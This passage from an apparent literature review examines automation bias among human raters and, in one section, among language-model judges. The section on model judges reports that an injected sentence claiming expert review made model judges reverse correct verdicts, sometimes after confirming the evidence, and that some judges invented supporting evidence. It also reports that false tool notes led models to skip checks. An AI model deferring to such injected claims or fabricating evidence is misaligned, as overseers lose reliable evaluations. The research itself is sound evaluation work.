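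| What raters saw | Accuracy where the aid's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (implied by the total) | 69.8% |

One chart caption gives the unaided total as 69.3%, but the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts are consistent with 67.3%. Also showing raters the aid's confidence, alongside its reasoning and verdicts, made little difference. They scored 84% when the verdict was right and again did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

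Raters who saw the aid's reasoning and verdicts moved towards the verdict about equally whether it was right or wrong. Unaided raters gave the same answer as the aid on 71.3% of the sentences where it was right and 38.5% of those where it was wrong. Seeing the reasoning and verdicts raised agreement by about 15 points where the aid was right and by 16 or 17 where it was wrong. These raters still disagreed with some verdicts, so they were not simply copying them. The quotations raised agreement by 8 points where the aid was right and lowered it slightly where it was wrong.

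If agreeing with a right verdict counts as a hit and agreeing with a wrong one as a false alarm, raters' sensitivity (d′) is about 0.85 without an aid, 0.95 with the reasoning and verdicts, and 1.18 with the quotations. The reasoning and verdicts mostly made raters more willing to agree, while the quotations made them better at telling when the aid was right.

Every form of aid made raters slower, so those who followed a wrong verdict had, on average, spent longer on the sentence than people working alone. Haste therefore does not explain the harm. These raters may have spent the extra time reading the aid's argument instead of testing it. Similarly, some participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments opened every reading and still missed the contradiction.

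It is less clear which part of the output makes raters worse. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made them significantly worse where it was wrong (p = 0.042), whereas a verdict alone did not. However, the largest drop among the non-significant conditions was almost as large, so the experiment gives little evidence that a verdict alone is safe. The debate neither helped nor harmed raters, perhaps because it was twice as long as any other aid and they ignored it.

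The good result for quotations also needs some caution. Its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, and the standard errors are compatible with a loss of around five points where the verdict was wrong. The gain disappeared in a later wave, when the raters had more practice. This experiment gives stronger evidence of harm from reasoning and verdicts (p < 0.001).

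These results mainly concern commission errors, and sorting the sentences by the aid's verdict cannot isolate omission errors. A wrong verdict may label a true sentence inaccurate or a false sentence accurate. A rater who accepts the false sentence has missed a problem that the aid failed to report, which resembles an omission error, but the rater has also seen a verdict that the sentence is accurate. Jain and colleagues report the two cases together. The aid also reached a verdict on every sentence, so their figures cannot show whether having an aid makes people less watchful when it gives no warning. The term "commission error" may not even fit raters who saw only quotations, because they had no verdict to follow.

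An earlier experiment included an aid, ChatGPT 3.5, that often expressed uncertainty. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. ChatGPT had correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. It had called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and expressed uncertainty about the other 13.

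Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT mislabelled as false was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who had to read its assessment than among people who saw no fact-check. These look like commission errors, although the participants' main independent evidence was presumably what they already knew about the news. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about was 9.12 points higher.

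The higher belief is not clearly an omission or a commission error, because ChatGPT had neither failed to respond nor given wrong advice. ChatGPT called more than half of the headlines false, so participants may have taken "unsure" as a sign that a headline was more likely to be true, much as a pilot takes an unlit warning lamp to mean that nothing is wrong. But the effect rests on two headlines and an unplanned analysis (p = 0.03), and the researchers report no similar rise in belief for the 13 true headlines with the same label.

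Overall, ChatGPT's assessments did not significantly change how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by people improved it by 18 points. Most of that improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT had confirmed only three of those, so the difference does not show that readers discount a machine's help.

### Model judges that defer to a claim

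Since models now do much of the rating, researchers have begun to ask whether they make similar errors. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database or fixing a software fault. The judges could get independent evidence by running code, querying databases and opening files. The researchers then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's original verdict.

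This single sentence led judges to reverse up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived and then failed the agent anyway. A panel of other models classified the reversed verdicts and found that the two judges made by Anthropic had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred in 67% and 75% of cases. The two open-weight judges more often stopped searching early or invented evidence for the expert's view.

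If the classification is right, the Anthropic models showed something close to what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, which means following a machine while aware of contrary evidence. The record is much clearer than in the experiments on people, because the judge wrote the evidence down before overriding it. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer, so the record may make the process look more deliberate than it was.

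When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a one-line instruction to disregard earlier verdicts, the share of its correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%. But the note also corrected some of the judge's wrong verdicts, and the instruction reduced the share corrected from 30% to 12%.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code and supplied notes in the style of an analysis tool. Some notes falsely claimed that a necessary safety check was present, and others falsely claimed that it was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations.

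During an ordinary audit, one of the models, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could recognise most of the false assurances, but in the ordinary audit it often accepted them without checking. Liu and Gao think this is because an alarm prompts the model to look for the missing check, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to move on.

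Brown and colleagues found the opposite tendency in four of their five sets of tasks, where a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. The specificity of the claims may explain the difference. Liu and Gao's alarms named an operation, so a model could look at that operation and find the check. The supposed expert in Brown and colleagues' study said only that the agent had left some requirements unmet, which a judge can refute only by going through every requirement.

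Neither experiment had human participants, and the resemblance to people may be superficial. A model does not get tired or operate a joystick, so it may defer for other reasons, such as training that rewards agreement with users. The experiments do show that a wrong claim can mislead a judge who has access to independent evidence and even reads it correctly. Whether a false all-clear misleads human raters more than a false alarm remains open. Liu and Gao's design could test this with people if, in an answer like the one about limescale, half of the wrong flags marked a false sentence as correct and half marked a true one as false.

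## Accountability and rewards for accuracy

People might check a machine's output more carefully if they expected to have to defend their decisions. Skitka and her colleagues tested this form of accountability in the 1990s. But researchers also use the word for arrangements that don't require people to defend their decisions, such as a bonus for correct answers, so we need a narrower definition before we can compare results.

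### Who answers to whom, and for what

Accountability here means expecting to have to justify one's judgment to someone. For example, a rater who checks a chatbot's answers for mistakes is accountable if she expects an editor to review some of those answers and ask why she passed them.

Felt responsibility is the rater's sense that the result depends on them. Having an editor is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Hall (2015) reviews research on "felt accountability", a person's perception of how accountable they are, which can differ between people working under the same rule. Monitoring means that someone observes or records the work, for instance with software that logs how long each answer stays on the screen. A monitored rater may never have to give a reason, and could log a long viewing time by leaving an answer open without reading it. Payment for accuracy rewards a correct judgment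 however the rater reached it, including by luck or by copying.

Demands for justification also vary. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability, and three of their distinctions matter for raters.

People can be asked to defend how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). The editor could ask which sources a rater consulted, or count the errors the rater missed. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the weaknesses of both approaches for intelligence analysts. Process rules can become rituals that people perform to impress their superiors. Outcome targets tempt people to game the score, for example by taking on more of the easy cases.

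Timing matters because a rater who knows about Friday's meeting before reading an answer can look for objections while still undecided, whereas one who learns of it afterwards may only look for ways to defend a judgment already made. Knowing the audience's views also matters, because a rater who knows what the editor thinks can save effort by agreeing, while one who doesn't has to anticipate objections from several sides.

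Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said the form that helps comes before the decision, involves an audience whom people respect but whose views they do not know, and puts them under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Other forms of accountability can make judgment worse. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people more easily distracted by uninformative cues and more susceptible to plausible but wrong arguments. Raters of fluent text often encounter such cues and arguments.

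Tetlock and Mellers also use signal detection theory to show the limits of accountability. When the evidence for two conclusions overlaps, people will make errors however strong the pressure, although the pressure may change which errors they make. A rater who fears blame for missed errors can lower the criterion and flag more outputs, whether or not they contain errors. Sensitivity improves only if accountability leads the rater to gather more evidence or to take in more of the evidence already available.

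### Students and professional pilots

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the main experiment in favour of accountability. The experiment used the same kind of simulated flight task that Skitka described to NASA. The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their responses, their response times or their tracking of the target. A control group was not accountable for any of these.

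Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors. This makes sense, because students accountable for tracking had good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid, while those accountable for speed would lose time by checking a gauge before obeying a message.

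Accountable students missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong directives, so they seem to have made better use of the instruments. A lower threshold for pressing buttons probably does not explain the benefit, because it would have reduced missed events but led students to follow more of the wrong directives.

The researchers attributed omission errors to reduced vigilance, and commission errors partly to a failure to consider other information and partly to a belief that the aid's judgment was superior. This is less optimistic than the NASA report, which attributed commission errors mostly to a failure to look. Requiring justification can make people look at the gauges, but it may not change how much they trust the aid.

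Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Imposed accountability had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and they made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which covered two groups of participants, also reported the benefit for people who saw themselves as accountable.

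The link between feeling accountable and checking instruments is only correlational, because the researchers could not assign pilots a feeling as they could a condition. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more instruments, without one causing the other. Checking might also have caused the feeling, if pilots who had just checked everything then described themselves as accountable. Mosier and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely. To show that the feeling affects checking, an experiment would have to change the feeling and then observe a change in checking.

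The student and pilot results may differ because the two groups started with different levels of accountability. Airline pilots already answer to an employer, a regulator and their passengers, so making them accountable to an experimenter may add little. Students doing a task for course credit start with almost no accountability, which leaves more room for an effect. Simulator studies with professional pilots also tend to be small, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. The pilot result therefore doesn't show that accountability fails with experts, but the student result may not apply to them.

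A study using a different task gives the students' result some support. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat display, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. The accountable students may have learned not to follow the less reliable aid, or searched the display more carefully. The study needs repeating with more people, because each combination of conditions had only about 13 if the groups were equal.

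In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources together with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more. This shows that expecting to justify a strategy changes how people work with a machine, but not that it helps them catch the machine's mistakes.

Crowd workers who rate model outputs probably resemble the students more than the pilots. Many work anonymously, for one short session, and never learn how their ratings were used. If the cockpit results carry over at all, requiring raters to justify their ratings could help these workers most.

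### A duty to check text written by a model

Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, came close to testing this. They ran six experiments in which 1,370 participants played employees reviewing AI-written material before using it or sending it out. In one experiment, participants worked for a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four social media posts about a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate. The third said the shop was open around the clock, and the fourth promised free shipping on all orders. The client's brief gave the real opening hours and limited free shipping to orders over $50, so participants had independent evidence against both errors.

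The researchers told one group to check everything thoroughly, submit the posts to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the other group that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client. The first group therefore had to justify their decisions and knew this before judging. But they were also told to check more carefully and to expect a manager to see the posts. Any of these differences could have affected the results, perhaps in opposite directions, because people who expect a second check may take less care with the first. The task was also role play, so participants knew that no client would suffer from their mistakes.

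Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the primary driver of AI complacency, which they define as intentionally neglecting to validate an AI system's output. This definition is narrower than the one in cockpit research, which includes people who check too rarely without intending to. Their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests because, as with the pilots, the analysis appears to use how accountable participants said they felt rather than the group they were assigned to.

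The problem is serious in the experiment with the posts, where participants rated their accountability at an average of 6.07 out of 7 in the high-accountability group and 5.63 in the other. Group assignment accounts for only about 4% of the variation in these ratings. Nearly all of the rest comes from differences between people in the same group, some of whom would presumably take any job more seriously than others.

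Participants who felt less accountable had higher complacency scores, and those with higher complacency scores were more likely to accept the false posts but not the true ones. Each additional point of complacency was associated with 75% higher odds of accepting the post about opening hours. Felt accountability was not significantly related to accepting either false post when complacency was held constant. For the post about shipping, the estimates for the direct relation and the indirect relation through complacency had opposite signs, so people who felt less accountable may not have accepted it more often overall.

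Another of the experiments gives better evidence. Participants reviewed an email for a car dealer that wrongly extended an online-only offer to customers in the showroom. The instructions had a much larger effect on felt accountability this time (6.32 against 3.56), explaining nearly half of its variation. People who felt less accountable were again more complacent, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the email. If these relations are causal, the difference in felt accountability implies roughly 30% higher odds of accepting the false email in the group that felt less accountable, though the confidence interval nearly includes no effect.

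The argument relies on these regressions, but a simpler comparison would answer the question more directly. Le and Kunz randomly assigned participants to conditions and recorded whether each participant accepted each text. The difference between the two groups' acceptance rates for false texts would estimate the effect of the instructions without relying on how participants felt. Comparing the rates for true texts would show whether the accountable group had merely rejected more texts, true or false.

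Le and Kunz also compared process with outcome accountability. Participants reviewed an AI-written letter that attributed a television fault to the customer's power supply, although the diagnostic report indicated a possible defect inside the set. Some participants learned that the company would evaluate them on following its claims procedure, and others that it would evaluate them on results, including customer satisfaction. More complacent participants were more prone to commission errors in the procedure group, but not in the results group.

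Le and Kunz take this as support for outcome accountability. But following a company's procedure is close to the ritual that Tetlock and Mellers warn about, and it differs from explaining one's reasoning to a critical reader. The results group also did not make significantly fewer commission errors overall. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the more demanding form of process accountability that an editor could impose on raters.

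### Why a bonus is a different test

Researchers who study ratings of text can offer raters money more easily than they can arrange for them to justify their ratings to an editor. Beck and colleagues found no clear benefit from a bonus for accuracy among people reviewing emissions figures. This result need not contradict the cockpit finding, because a bonus and a demand for justification encourage different behaviour when the machine is usually right.

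Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system was more accurate than the average crowd worker, so a worker paid for each correct judgment would do better by copying every verdict than by working alone. A bonus could therefore strengthen automation bias while raising accuracy. A worker who had to explain each judgment to an editor might not be able to justify it by citing the system, and would then need to look for a source even when the system was right.

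The effect of accountability depends heavily on who holds the rater accountable, though. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers may expect those who hold them accountable to value an algorithm's advice. If so, following the advice is the easiest decision to defend. This hypothesis is about financial managers, but it could apply just as well to raters whose employer built the aid.

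Requiring raters to justify their ratings might even increase over-reliance on an aid that explains its verdicts. A pilot who obeyed a false fire warning still had to find words to defend the decision, whereas a rater who accepts a model's critique can repeat it. Accountable people can also be more susceptible to plausible but wrong arguments. An experiment could test this by requiring justification both from raters who see only a verdict and from raters who also see an argument for it.

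A bonus also cannot help people find errors they have no way to detect. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and could change their answers after seeing an AI system's advice. People had written all of the reviews, so the study did not test how people rate model output. It does show that money can do little on a hard task, since unaided people typically get only about 55% of these judgments right.

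Everyone in the study earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and for a third of the reviews they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. The penalty increased the difference between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. If careful reading raised accuracy from 50% (guessing) to 55%, it would earn an average of 2.5 cents more per review with the bonus alone and 6.5 cents more with the penalty. At the study's guaranteed wage of $20 an hour, those amounts equal the pay for about 5 and 12 seconds of work.

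The penalty did not make people better at using the advice. When the system wrongly disagreed with a correct judgment, they were 6% less likely to keep that judgment if the advice came without an explanation, and 8% less likely if it came with one written by ChatGPT. With ChatGPT's explanations, they were also 5% less likely to correct a mistake after good advice. Le and Kunz cite an earlier version of the study, under a title to the effect that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decisions, but the results in the later version are mixed. Every participant had a bonus throughout, so the study did not compare having a bonus with having none.

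A failure to improve on such a task is weak evidence about the effect of accountability. Students who felt more pressure in the flight task could check the instruments, but someone reading a hotel review has nothing comparable to check, and more pressure may only make them less confident.

Beck and colleagues' null result can't be explained that way, because their reviewers could check every figure against the company's table. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that people miss errors only because too little money is at stake. It leaves open whether the reviewers would have read the table more carefully if they had expected someone to ask which row a figure came from.

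A fair comparison would vary accountability and rewards separately on the same texts. *The social context of accountability* did this with people who rated job performance. Some raters expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and others expected a reward. A version for model outputs could add planted errors that raters can catch by looking them up, and a group with neither incentive.

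### Justifying a preference between two essays

What raters would have to justify is less clear when they choose between two answers than when they hunt for errors. Suppose a model has written two essays on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre, and a rater prefers essay A. Essay A is well organised but says that one city's charge cut traffic by half. Essay B is clumsier, but it correctly says the charge cut traffic by a fifth, and it discusses what the charge costs poorer drivers.

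When the editor asks why, the rater replies that A is clearer and gives more striking evidence. Both statements are true, and the editor may well accept them. But the rater has missed the false figure and even counted it in A's favor. A student in the flight task could not have defended a wrong response this way, because the experimenter could point to the gauge.

The rater has made at least two judgments, and accountability could affect them differently. The first is whether the traffic figure is right, which the rater can check against a source. Having to justify this judgment works much as it did in the cockpit, provided that the editor asks about the figure. The second is how much weight to give accuracy relative to clarity. Two raters can explain their choices carefully and still disagree. Unless the agency has specified how to weigh the two, there may be no error for accountability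 to reduce.

Outcome accountability is hard to apply here because no outcome shows whether a preference was right. If the agency instead compared the rater's choice with what most other raters chose, the rater would be answering to an audience whose views are easy to guess, and the safest choice might be the polished essay that others are likely to favour.

Process accountability seems more promising if the agency asks raters, before they read anything, to identify the factual claim each essay most depends on and to record how they checked it. This would probably reveal the problem with the traffic figure, but it would also take longer and turn part of the comparison into fact-checking.

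Raters write short explanations of their choices for some preference datasets, but this does not make them accountable unless someone will read and question the explanations. A rater who writes an explanation after choosing may only be defending a decision already made.

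## Workload and time pressure

Accountability can help raters only if they have the time and attention to check what they approve. Workload is one of the best-known moderators of automation bias, but researchers use the word for several conditions that affect people differently.

### Four things called workload

Suppose a rater at an online pharmacy checks a chatbot's answers about medicines. Her job could become harder in four ways. She could have a competing task, such as replying to customers' messages while she reads. She could have a time limit, such as one minute per answer. The answers could be harder to check, if they covered five interacting drugs instead of the dose of one. Or flagging an answer could take more effort than passing it, if passing took a single click but flagging meant typing a correction.

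A competing task draws a rater's attention away from the answer even if she has plenty of time. A time limit restricts how much she can look up. She may get a difficult item wrong with or without an aid, so difficulty strengthens automation bias only if the aid does more harm on hard items than on easy ones. All three conditions would probably reduce her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

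Making errors more effortful to flag could have a different effect. A rater may recognise an error but decide that it isn't worth typing a correction. Her criterion for flagging has then risen, while her sensitivity is unchanged.

### Competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulator over four half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched for malfunctions and missed some of them. They did poorly at catching the malfunctions the routine missed, at least when its reliability stayed constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught these malfunctions very efficiently.

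*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 participants. Four gauges produced 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. If the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

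Missing these malfunctions seems to have required both the pressure of two competing tasks and a machine that appeared to be monitoring the gauges. Being busy does not fully explain the misses. The same participants had high detection rates when they practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, although the other two tasks competed for their attention just as much.

Competing tasks do impair monitoring somewhat, even when the monitoring isn't automated. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people who monitored the gauges by hand responded faster when the computer took over the tracking or fuel task. Their accuracy also improved, though not quite significantly, and the benefit faded with practice.

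In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey based their account of complacency on the contrast between doing several tasks and doing one. People with several tasks attend mostly to the manual ones and check the automated one less often. Checking less often is sensible if the automation rarely fails and complacent if it fails often, but either way it leads to omission errors when something goes wrong between checks.

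The experimenters' instructions may have exaggerated the effect. The experimenters told participants to focus on the tracking and the fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also to supervise the automation and catch whatever it missed. Some of the neglect may therefore have come from following instructions. People with only the gauges to watch had no other task to put first, so comparing the two experiments can't separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their priority. Employers set similar priorities when they introduce automation so that staff can concentrate on something else.

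Many researchers concluded from such results that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that others have found it in some single tasks too, and suggests that the bias depends on how complex the machine's output is to verify. This complexity seems to add up across tasks, so one laborious check might have the same effect as several easy ones. In an experiment the article cites (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), people who monitored plain numbers and had to remember the limits did worse than people who monitored gauges with marked danger zones. A false date in a paragraph resembles a plain number because nothing on the page marks it as wrong.

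### Difficult prescriptions and interruptions

Both missing and false alerts misled the 120 medical students in the prescribing experiment, even though they had only one task. Lyell and colleagues also varied the task's difficulty. Students had to prescribe three medicines in simple scenarios and eight in complex ones. The complex scenarios also included more symptoms, conditions and test results that might make a medicine unsafe. In some simple scenarios, a dose calculation interrupted the students while they were reading about a drug. They had to find three pieces of information and hold them in memory before they could continue.

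| Scenario | Unsafe medicine prescribed, no alerts in use | Unsafe medicine prescribed, alert missing | Safe medicine withheld, no alerts in use | Safe medicine withheld, false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed the students' error rate when the alerts were wrong. A missing alert raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points in simple scenarios, 25 in interrupted ones and 27 in complex ones, so the harm was, if anything, slightly smaller when the work was harder.

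This null result is weak evidence. Students without alerts missed almost as many errors in the simple scenarios as in the complex ones, so the complex scenarios may not have been much harder. After an interruption, students could see where they had left off because the half-finished prescription was still on the screen. Lyell and colleagues also chose the sample size to detect a difference of at least 25 points between students with and without alerts. Detecting a change in this difference with workload would usually take many more people.

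*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, measured how often students opened the drug reference and how long they spent reading it. They opened the entry that would have revealed a mistake about equally often in simple and complex scenarios. In scenarios where they used the reference, they spent 33.6% of their time reading it if the scenario was simple and 19.5% if it was complex. Given the median times per scenario, that is roughly 55 seconds of reading for the three medicines in a simple scenario and 63 seconds for the eight in a complex one. The students therefore seem to have spread nearly the same amount of checking over more than twice as many medicines, although the estimate is rough because the times and the percentages cover slightly different sets of scenarios.

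The alerts also reduced checking. Without alerts, students spent 34% of their time on the reference, compared with 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with incorrect ones. Of those who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still withheld the safe medicine, a result similar to what Manzey and colleagues found.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* summarises another analysis, which found that students who made omission errors experienced less mental load than those who did not. This is compatible with high load causing errors, because checking takes effort and a student who skips it has an easier time. A researcher who measures workload by how demanding people found a task may therefore find that the people who report the least load make the most errors, even if increasing any person's load would lead that person to make more errors.

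### Time limits

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a pathology experiment that included time limits. Jovchevski and colleagues took their example of strong automation bias from this experiment. Experts judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged them again with the AI system's estimates shown. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images. The AI was a working system, and it was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

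The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. Experts switched from a correct estimate to an incorrect one in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (about 7%), and did so no more often under time pressure. When they did switch under pressure, however, their estimates were further from the true value.

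The two results are compatible because the 25% threshold doesn't measure the size of an error. Suppose the true value is 15%, an expert's first estimate is 20% and the system's is 45%. An unhurried expert might settle on 30% and a hurried one on 40%. Each has crossed the threshold once, but the hurried expert is wrong by 25 points and the unhurried one by 15.

The conditions may also have differed in how often reversals occurred, but the experiment was too small to show it. Each condition had about 280 aided estimates and, if the reversals divided evenly, 19 reversals. With so few, a real difference, such as 5% in one condition and 8% in the other, could easily be mistaken for chance. The comparison of error sizes uses the same reversals, so it also needs repeating.

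Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight the experts gave to the system's prediction. It influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and time pressure increased its share. Some of this weight may be spurious, because the experts looked at each image again. If the prediction reflected something in the image that an expert had missed at first, the second look could move the expert's estimate towards the prediction even if the expert ignored it. Hurried first estimates were probably less accurate, which would make this problem worse under time pressure.

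Relying more on the system when hurried improved the experts' performance overall and reduced the harm that time pressure had done to their unaided estimates, so it was not necessarily a mistake. An expert with only ten seconds might reasonably rely on advice that they would question if they had a minute.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested time limits on a task where people could work out the right answer themselves. In each puzzle, participants chose medicine for an imaginary alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. Some saw an AI system's recommendation and explanation before they answered, and others saw them only after giving a first answer. Two on-screen timers created time pressure, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle.

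One experiment assigned 316 people to work with or without time pressure. Those under time pressure followed wrong recommendations more, and answered faster, when the advice came first than in the other conditions. People without time pressure did not show this pattern. Time pressure may have had this effect because checking a recommendation takes more steps than accepting it.

In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Their behaviour changed when they first faced time pressure and stayed much the same after it was removed. Raters who learn to save time by following the machine when they are busy may therefore keep doing so when their workload falls. A study that switches the same people between slow and fast conditions can also underestimate the effect of time pressure for this reason.

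Earlier results conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure sometimes increased and sometimes reduced reliance on AI advice, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Rosbach and colleagues mention one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. Time pressure should probably be treated as a moderator whose effect varies with the task, rather than one that always makes people defer.

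### Extra effort for one response

Rating tasks often make one answer more laborious than another. Beck and colleagues tested this in the largest of the experiments on suggestion review. Each of their 2,784 participants saw ten emissions tables, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers gave everyone the rules for deciding which emissions counted.

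The experiment crossed three conditions, each with two versions, which made eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, and the others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the others.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus for accuracy.

The researchers scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

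People who had to type corrections marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong figures but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, versus 66% in the other group (p = 0.028). In a regression controlling for participants' characteristics and time spent, the typing requirement still reduced both corrections and false alarms, but accuracy did not differ.

This looks like a shift of criterion. The small effort of typing a number seems to have been enough to make people want a stronger reason before objecting. That shift alone would have slightly reduced accuracy in this experiment. If people flagged 10 percentage points fewer of both the wrong and the right figures, they would accept on average 0.4 more wrong figures and 0.3 more right ones, so their accuracy on the seven tables would fall by about 1.4 percentage points.

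Accuracy rose slightly instead, so false alarms must have fallen by more than accepted errors increased. Requiring people to supply the right value may have improved sensitivity a little, because they then have to look for it and sometimes find that the machine's value was correct. But the two-point gain disappeared in the regression, so it needs little explanation.

The abstract says that requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but it doesn't mention the fall in false alarms. The abstract of the journal version by Beck and colleagues drops the word "engagement" but still leaves out the false alarms and overall accuracy. A reader of either abstract would probably assume that the requirement made people worse at the task overall, but it did not.

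In ordinary work, where most suggestions are right, the same shift would raise accuracy while letting more errors through, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would consider it a success. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group flags. Flagging a suggestion would then take no more effort than accepting it, although the second group would still need to check the flags. The problem is probably worse with prose, because correcting a paragraph takes much longer than typing a number. Asking raters to justify only their flags creates a similar imbalance, so a rule meant to make them accountable could lead them to flag less.

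The result has a close precedent in survey research, where people give fewer answers that lead to follow-up questions, but not in the cockpit experiments, where a higher workload meant more tasks. It is better evidence about the design of rating forms than about whether busy people rely more on machines.

### Early errors, attitudes and kinds of mistake

People were about equally careful with the last seven figures whether the first three were wrong or right. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have already held opinions of AI too firm for three examples to change, or may have judged each figure afresh. Participants apparently received no feedback, so those who missed the early errors would have had no reason to change their opinion.

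The bonus also had little effect. It paid £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, on top of £1.95 for the task, so a participant could expect an extra 7.5 pence on average. Corrections rose slightly, along with false alarms, but accuracy did not improve.

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with less favourable attitudes corrected more figures, missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they made more false alarms. Favourable attitudes still predicted lower accuracy after adjusting for demographic differences and time spent. More than half of the participants had not taken the survey, and they performed much like its more favourable respondents.

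The sceptics' advantage may partly reflect the unusual number of errors. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so flagging more readily tends to improve accuracy, even for someone who is no better at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. The same suspicion could make sceptics less accurate when most suggestions are right. Sceptics evidently had a lower threshold for flagging errors, but testing whether employing them would improve ordinary pre-annotation would require a set with fewer errors. The survey also does not show that their attitudes caused the difference, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

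The kind of mistake affected detection far more than any of the three experimental conditions did. Participants caught 82% of figures with a misspelling or a confused digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

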